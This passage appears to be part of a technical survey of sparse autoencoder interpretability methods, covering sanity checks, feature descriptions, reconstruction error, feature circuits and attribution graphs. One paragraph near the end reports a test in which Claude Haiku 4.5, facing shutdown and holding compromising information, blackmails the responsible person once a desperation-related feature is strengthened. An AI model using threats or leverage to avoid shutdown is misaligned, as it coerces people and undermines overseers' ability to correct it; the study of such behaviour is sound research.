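*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. Its main SAEs had 73,728 features and took activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting direction during training. When GPT-4o-mini used feature descriptions to predict which passages activated a feature, its accuracy averaged 0.88 for this SAE and 0.90 for a fully trained one.

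Using random parts also made little difference on other measures. In detecting a concept with a single feature, the restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and the trained SAE scored 0.72. Another test involved editing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan without changing the language its people speak. The restricted SAEs scored 0.73 on this test and the trained SAE scored 0.72.

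These results are less damaging than they first appear, because the restricted decoder could still learn a good deal. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. A decoder direction that starts perpendicular to a concept can turn until their similarity is 0.6 before it reaches the limit on its movement. More importantly, the encoder determines when a feature fires, and training could change the encoder freely in this version.

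When the encoder's directions were random and fixed, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. In the fully trained SAE, at least two-thirds must have done so, because the average score was 0.90. Training the encoder therefore makes features much easier to describe, though a sizable minority can be described without it.

Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a critique of the measures rather than a judgment of SAEs. Their results on artificial data suggest that good reconstruction can also be a misleading sign that an SAE has found the true features. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of 3,200 known features with widely varying frequencies, even though they explained about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

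### Controlling false discoveries

Searching a large dictionary for features related to a topic can also turn up many unrelated ones by chance. If none of 32,768 features were related to sentiment, a test with a 5 percent false positive rate would still select about 1,600 of them.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each feature an artificial partner. The partners have the same correlations with the other features as the originals do, but contain no additional information about the labels. A classifier then learns to predict sentiment from the features and partners together. For each feature, the method computes

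W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its partner|

If a feature is irrelevant, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The researcher therefore counts the strongly negative values to estimate how many strongly positive ones are due to chance, and sets the threshold accordingly.

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active features of a Pythia-70M SAE, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With a target false discovery rate of 10 percent, it selected 129 features, and on average at most about 13 of these should be false discoveries. This guarantee depends on a good model of how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian, which is a rough approximation because SAE features are usually zero and never negative.

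The method tests whether a feature is relevant to one task, so the other 383 features may still be meaningful. For example, a feature that detects Arabic script perfectly would fail a sentiment test. The method also does not check whether a feature's description is accurate. It is most useful for a researcher who has many candidate features and wants to know which are worth describing.

### Better ways to write descriptions

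Most descriptions cover only the text that activates a feature. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues also looked at what a feature does to the output in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). One of their methods multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores, which shows the tokens the feature promotes. Another strengthens the feature and records which token scores change most. For example, one feature fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest that the feature is about trade wars and bidding wars.

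To test whether descriptions captured a feature's effect on the output, researchers gave a language model a description and three sets of texts, and had it pick the set generated with that feature strengthened. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the model chose correctly 49 percent of the time with standard descriptions and 56.5 percent with descriptions based on the tokens a feature promotes. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

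To test whether a description matched the inputs that activate a feature, another model used it to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had a higher average activation, by any margin. Standard descriptions passed about 57 percent of the time, and descriptions that combined input and output information passed 67 percent.

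Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output information to find text that activates supposedly dead features. They succeeded with 62 percent of the features they tested in the residual stream and 9 percent of those in the MLP layers. They tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, and most successful prompts were just the beginning-of-text marker followed by a single token. A feature can therefore appear dead because the test sample lacked the right text.

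Another approach is to test a description before accepting it. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), agents based on GPT-5 propose four descriptions of a feature, write text that should activate it, measure its activation, and then accept, revise or reject each description. Neuronpedia, a public online catalogue of features, described one feature as detecting English contractions ending in "n't". The agents tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". Neuronpedia's description had made much the same error as the one in the "don't stop" case.

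Han and colleagues compared the agents' descriptions with Neuronpedia's in three models. They measured how reliably text written from a description activated the feature. At layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, Neuronpedia's descriptions scored 0.12 and the agents' scored 0.67. Across all 12 layers tested, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.59, while accuracy at predicting activations on existing text rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The figures for individual layers are rough because each covers just ten features.

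The two gains may differ partly because they were measured differently. Text generated from a description that covers only one of a feature's triggers can still activate the feature every time, so the first measure favours narrow descriptions. The older scores favour broad ones, so a description should do well on both.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) presents a system that, once trained, describes features without example passages. It adds a feature's direction to a language model's activations, and the model's later layers are trained to write the description. The best version, based on Gemma 3 27B and trained on 48,000 examples, produced descriptions that agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3, 80.5 and 56.1 percent of features in three test sets. Without this training, the model's descriptions agreed for 1.2 to 2.5 percent. The system also worked on a second dictionary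 for the same layer without further training.

Meng and colleagues' system describes a feature from its decoder direction alone, which could save much of the computation needed to describe a new dictionary. They measured its agreement with existing descriptions, but both the training and test descriptions came from Neuronpedia, so the system may have learned Neuronpedia's mistakes. The encoder determines when a feature fires, so without it the system may be unable to tell that a feature responds to "can't" but not to "won't".

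### When one description fits many features

A description can be accurate without distinguishing a feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier study. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information (log₂ 722), but a label supplied 6.65 bits on average, which left uncertainty equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

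This sample probably overstates the problem for a whole dictionary, because the sample contains many features for closely related grammatical concepts. It also mixes features from two models and many layers, so several features could correctly share a label. The experts noted some distinctions that the labels left out, such as whether a plural-noun feature fired in algebra or in scientific text.

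Ordinary scores do not reveal this problem, since "plural nouns" can predict the activations of every feature that carries the label. McCann proposed, but did not run, a test that would. For each feature, a researcher pairs it with others that fire on similar text and collects passages on which only one of the pair fires. A language model then uses the feature's description to judge which passages the feature fires on. A description that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, the same as guessing.

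### How the large studies' claims hold up

In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues call a description weakly supported if the only evidence for it is a selection of passages that activate the feature. They consider the evidence stronger if the description passes tests on hard negatives and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. By this standard, most descriptions in a dictionary of millions of features are weakly supported.

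The evidence is strongest for the closely studied features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and another responds to addition functions whatever their names. A detector for one token could not do this, so the results from random networks give little reason to doubt these features. However, Templeton and colleagues rated specificity in detail for only four hand-picked features.

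The broader claims are weaker. Templeton and colleagues' random samples still show that features are easier to describe than neurons, but the study did not compare Sonnet with a randomised copy, so it cannot show how much of this difference reflects what the model learned. Gao and colleagues' token patterns are even less informative about this, because they work best for features tied to particular words, and random networks also produce such features. Neither study shows that features fire on all the text their descriptions cover. The largest dictionary that Tian and colleagues tested was a sixteenth the size of GPT-4's, so this sensitivity could be even lower in the dictionaries for GPT-4 and Sonnet.

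McCann's test would be most informative if researchers ran it on a random sample of features from a large dictionary, including rare ones, and on features from a randomised copy of the same model. They should compare features that fire on many different tokens, since both models can produce features that only detect particular words. They should also write new text from each description and record how often the feature fires on it, because McCann's test alone would not detect poor sensitivity. If the trained model's features scored much higher on both measures, that would be good evidence that the descriptions identify something the model has learned to represent.

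## Do features capture the model's own computation?

A feature can match its description and still play no part in the model's answer. Features explain what a model computes only if later layers use them. They also explain less of the computation when more of it depends on the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

In GPT-4, losing the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct hurt performance as much as a tenfold cut in training compute. If that part consisted only of features too rare for the dictionary, larger dictionaries would eventually recover it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined this by trying to predict an SAE's error from the original activation. The study used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted a linear map to 150,000 activations,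 and tested it on 97,000 others.

When an SAE is missing a feature, a linear map of the activation should predict the resulting error well. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the SAE never learned the direction of the second entry. The error is (0, 1), and a map that keeps only the second entry gives the right error for every activation. Errors caused by a threshold are harder for a linear map to predict. With a threshold of 0.5, a concept of strength 0.4 leaves an error of 0.4 and one of strength 0.7 leaves none, and no linear map can reproduce that jump.

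The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. At a fixed number of active features, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers. The unpredictable part may therefore account for some of the irreducible error that Gao and colleagues found. It fell somewhat in other layers, though there were fewer SAEs to compare.

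Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part, and its features were slightly harder to describe. Given these modest differences, the unpredictable part probably contains some unlearned features, but fewer than the predictable part. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the unpredictable part also affects the model's output. A more thorough search for each activation's code cut the total error by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed the unpredictable part, so a weak encoder is not the main cause of that part.

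SAE errors might also damage a model's predictions more than other errors of the same size. Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its reconstruction changed the predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that this comparison is unrealistic because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. They instead moved activations along the difference between two artificial activations, drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Compared with this baseline, SAE errors were not unusually damaging at layer 6. The gap was generally smaller at other layers too, though it varied.

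The fairer, more realistic baseline also weakens some evidence in favour of features. Adding any SAE's feature directions to the activations changed the output more than adding fully random directions did. Compared with the realistic baseline, some SAEs' features had a larger effect and others a smaller one, with sparser SAEs' features having the larger effects.

How features combine seems to matter, as well as which features are present. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built from SAE features. Small changes to a real activation have little effect on the model's output, but the artificial activations lacked this stability, even when they matched some statistical and geometric properties of real ones.

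### Changing a feature without removing the error

Let h be an activation, z its code, D the decoder matrix, b the decoder's constant and e the error, so that h = b + Dz + e. To change the code from z to z′, a researcher can use what Lamsiyah and colleagues call an error-preserving edit:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

This edit changes the chosen features and leaves the error e in place. Templeton and colleagues use the same edit to clamp a single feature. Replacing the whole activation with b + Dz′ also removes e, so the result mixes the effect of changing the features with the effect of removing the error.

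Suppose an SAE uses one feature of strength 3 to reconstruct the earlier activation (3, 1) as (3, 0), and the model's output is the activation's first entry plus twice its second.

| Edit | New activation | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| Set the feature to 0, keep the error | (0, 1) | 2 | −3 |
| Set the feature to 0, drop the error | (0, 0) | 0 | −5 |
| Leave the feature alone, drop the error | (3, 0) | 3 | −2 |

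The feature contributes 3 units, but full replacement makes its contribution look like 5. Here, subtracting the bottom row from the one above it gives the right answer. In a real model, subtraction is only approximate because later nonlinear layers can make the two effects interact.

Even if researchers keep the error, the edited activation may be one that the model would never produce, so Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using feature values that occur naturally and comparing the result with other edits of the same size. The error may also contain part of the concept under study, in which case removing the feature leaves that part behind.

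### An edit that works through an unused path

Even a clean edit with the expected effect can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3)

Only unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 tracks the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero.

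We now run the network on 3, which gives hidden units (3, 0, 3), and patch in the value from a run on 5 along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Between the two runs, unit 1 differs by 2 and unit 2 doesn't differ. Patching spreads this difference over both units, so the hidden units become (4, 1, 3) and the output becomes 2 + 3 = 5. This is the same output as changing the input to 5 would give, even though the patch didn't change unit 3. Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone would not have changed the output.

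Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. The model uses the order of the two names to choose between them. Swapping the names and patching the whole activation of the layer 8 MLP did not move the model towards the wrong name, but patching a single direction they found in that layer reduced its preference for the right name by 46.7 percent on average.

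The MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation cannot affect anything downstream. Patching only the part of the direction in those dimensions had no effect, and patching only the rest reduced the preference by 13.5 percent. Most of the effect therefore came from combining the two parts, as in the small network. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, enough to favour the wrong name on average. Without its disconnected part, that direction still reduced the preference by 127.5 percent.

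Makelov and colleagues found the misleading direction by searching for one with a large effect on the output. SAE training does not search for such effects, so its features should be less prone to the problem. But picking the best steering features from a dictionary of millions is also a search for large effects. Makelov and colleagues consider such edits safer in the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs, than inside an MLP layer.

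Redundancy can cause the opposite mistake, where a feature the model uses seems unnecessary. As with activation patching, if either of two features is enough to produce an answer, removing one doesn't change the answer, even though the model uses both. Some components also become active only when a researcher removes another one. To find out whether a feature has a backup, the researcher has to remove both it and the suspected backup.

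### Circuits made of features

Testing how several features work together gives stronger evidence than editing one. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for the features that make Pythia-70M choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. They treated the model as a graph in which each node was a feature or an SAE's error at one token position. Including the errors let them keep track of the computation that the features missed.

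To find a circuit, they estimated how much each node contributes to the difference between prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and kept the nodes with large effects. They scored the circuit's faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's average preference between the verb forms, M is the full model, C is the circuit with every other node held at its average value, and ∅ is the model with all nodes held at their averages. If m is 4 points for M, 3 for C and 0 for ∅, the faithfulness is 0.75.

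Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because each error node counts as one node but contains a whole vector. Removing the residual stream's error nodes made performance collapse, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

One circuit covered sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause and carry the subject's number to that point. The method is understandable, but the 86-node circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the model's preference for the correct verb form came from nodes outside it.

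Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to correct a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses. In its training data, gender perfectly predicted profession. A person removed the circuit's features that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance. By interpreting the features, the person had correctly predicted the effect of removing them, without any examples that separated gender from profession.

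### Tracing steps with transcoders

SAE features show what a model represents before and after an MLP layer, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Transcoders address this by learning to reproduce the layer's output from its input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

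Researchers replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model with transcoder features. With 10 million features, this replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard: the original model's predictions on them were correct, but made with less than 80 percent confidence.

To study a single prompt, researchers added back the reconstruction errors and fixed the attention patterns at their values in the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the original output, but may not compute it by the same steps. With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, errors and tokens. For example, a feature with activation 4 contributes 2 through a connection of strength 0.5. An attribution graph shows these contributions from the prompt to the answer.

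The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=" contains parallel paths. One computes the last digit. In this path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum at around 92. Together they give 95.

Features for pairs of digits are a necessary intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one term for each number, so

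input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

Suppose a "sum is 5" feature fires when its score is positive, and the score adds a separate contribution from each number. If the feature fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both of those scores are positive. The scores for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them must be positive, and the feature fires on that pair too. A single step of this kind therefore can't detect every pair with a given sum without also firing on other pairs.

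Suppressing the features for 6 as a last digit disrupted the last-digit path, left the size estimate mostly intact, and changed the answer to 98. General damage to the model would be unlikely to change only the last digit. However, the researchers suppressed features by setting them to the negative of their normal values, which never occurs naturally. The exact answers were also hard to predict. The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing the features for 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

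In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found that one feature's influence on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. When they made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In one example graph, 61 percent of the influence on the answer came through features rather than errors, compared with 37 percent when the graph used transcoders that each cover a single layer.

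A simple graph can also misrepresent the model. For a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another from layer to layer, while a cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into early features. If the original model has the chain, the simpler graph omits steps that the model performs.

Attribution graphs also leave out why the model attends to one token rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds a feature-based explanation of attention patterns. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs for open models, so outside researchers can test these limits.

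### Predicting effects from the weights

Attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead predict a feature's role from the model's weights, without running the model on any text. They compare the feature's encoder direction with the token embeddings to find which tokens should activate it and, like Gur-Arieh and colleagues, use its decoder direction to find which tokens it should promote. They also calculate how the feature should affect attention in the next layer.

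In the Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "freezing". In Llama 3.1 8B, features tied to input tokens were common in early layers and features tied to output tokens in late ones. In several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng removed 100 coherent features per layer and compared each with a feature of similar size that did not promote a coherent group. The coherent feature had a larger effect on its predicted token in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer.

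Liu and Deng got similar results for attention. Removing a feature that their method had flagged for directing attention typically changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much as removing a matched feature. These are causal predictions made before the intervention. But Liu and Deng tested each feature on the prompt that activated it most. Some of the effect on tokens also follows from arithmetic, because a direction that points towards a token's output vector raises that token's score unless later layers cancel it. Such tests show what a feature can do when it is strongly active, but they don't measure how often the model's answers depend on it.

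Weights also connect features to each other, but many of these connections never matter because the two features never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the earlier feature's average activation, with tokens counting more in the average when the later feature is more active. If two features never fire together, the result is zero. If the weight is 0.5 and the earlier feature always has activation 4 when the later one fires, the result is 2.

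Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic used these weighted connections to distinguish the two "green" features, then applied the method to several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down, and it has compromising information about the person responsible. The model normally recognised the test and refused to blackmail anyone. One feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern discussing it. Of these features, only that one led the model to blackmail when strengthened. The connections predicted which feature would steer the model, but the result does not show that this feature causes blackmail when nobody intervenes.

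Changing a feature may have different effects on two prompts that mean the same thing. In the multiple-choice study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, changing selected features shifted the models' preferences more than changing random active ones. But the same feature could push towards the right answer in one prompt format and away from it in another, and reordering the answer options could also reverse its effect. The features seemed to reflect competition between answers in a particular context rather than a general cause of mistakes.

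### Applying the same standard to topology

The topological studies described earlier do not meet this standard either. Neither Gardinazzi and colleagues' layer removals nor Jiang and colleagues' steering changed a loop while holding everything else fixed. This is difficult because many edits to the activations produce the same change in a barcode but may affect the output differently. A researcher would need to compare edits that close a loop with edits of the same size that leave it open.

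Loops among the tokens of a single prompt are better candidates than loops across prompts, because attention compares tokens within a prompt and the model never processes separate prompts together. But attention compares tokens using learned directions, whereas a barcode usually depends on straight-line distances, so two prompts with the same barcode can produce quite different attention.

The evidence is stronger for curves with labelled points. Interventions on the representations of weekdays in Mistral 7B and character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the models' answers as predicted, which supports the view that geometry matters to the computation. But these interventions relied on the labels, which a barcode does not include.

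### Testing a feature's part in a mechanism

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a targeted edit that has its predicted effect as moderate evidence that a feature is part of a mechanism. Stronger evidence requires controls for reconstruction error, prompts that change only the relevant meaning, and tests of other pathways. The steering results on Sonnet are mostly moderate evidence by these criteria. The tests on the Kobe Bryant prompt go further because they removed features that were active at their normal strengths and checked a contrasting question.

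The feature that detects a 6 and a 9 as last digits should fire on 36 + 59 and 16 + 29 but not on 36 + 58, whatever the wording of the question. To test whether the model uses the feature, a researcher would replace its value on 36 + 59 with its value on 36 + 58, keep the reconstruction error, and check that the features for sums ending in 5 weaken while those for the size of the sum do not. Restoring the features for sums ending in 5 to their original values should then undo most of the effect on the answer. If it didn't, the edit must have worked mainly through some other path.

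If the edit had little effect, the researcher would also remove other features that carry the last digit, to check whether they act as a backup. Repeating the test on a random sample of sums and reporting how much of the effect comes through error nodes would show whether the feature matters beyond a few chosen examples.

Passing these tests would show that the feature's direction carries part of the computation, but not that it is the only correct unit. Kantamneni and Tegmark explained addition in other models with a helix, and on that account the same last-digit calculation can be described as movement around a circle. To choose between the two accounts, researchers would have to apply both to the same model and find an edit for which they predict different answers.
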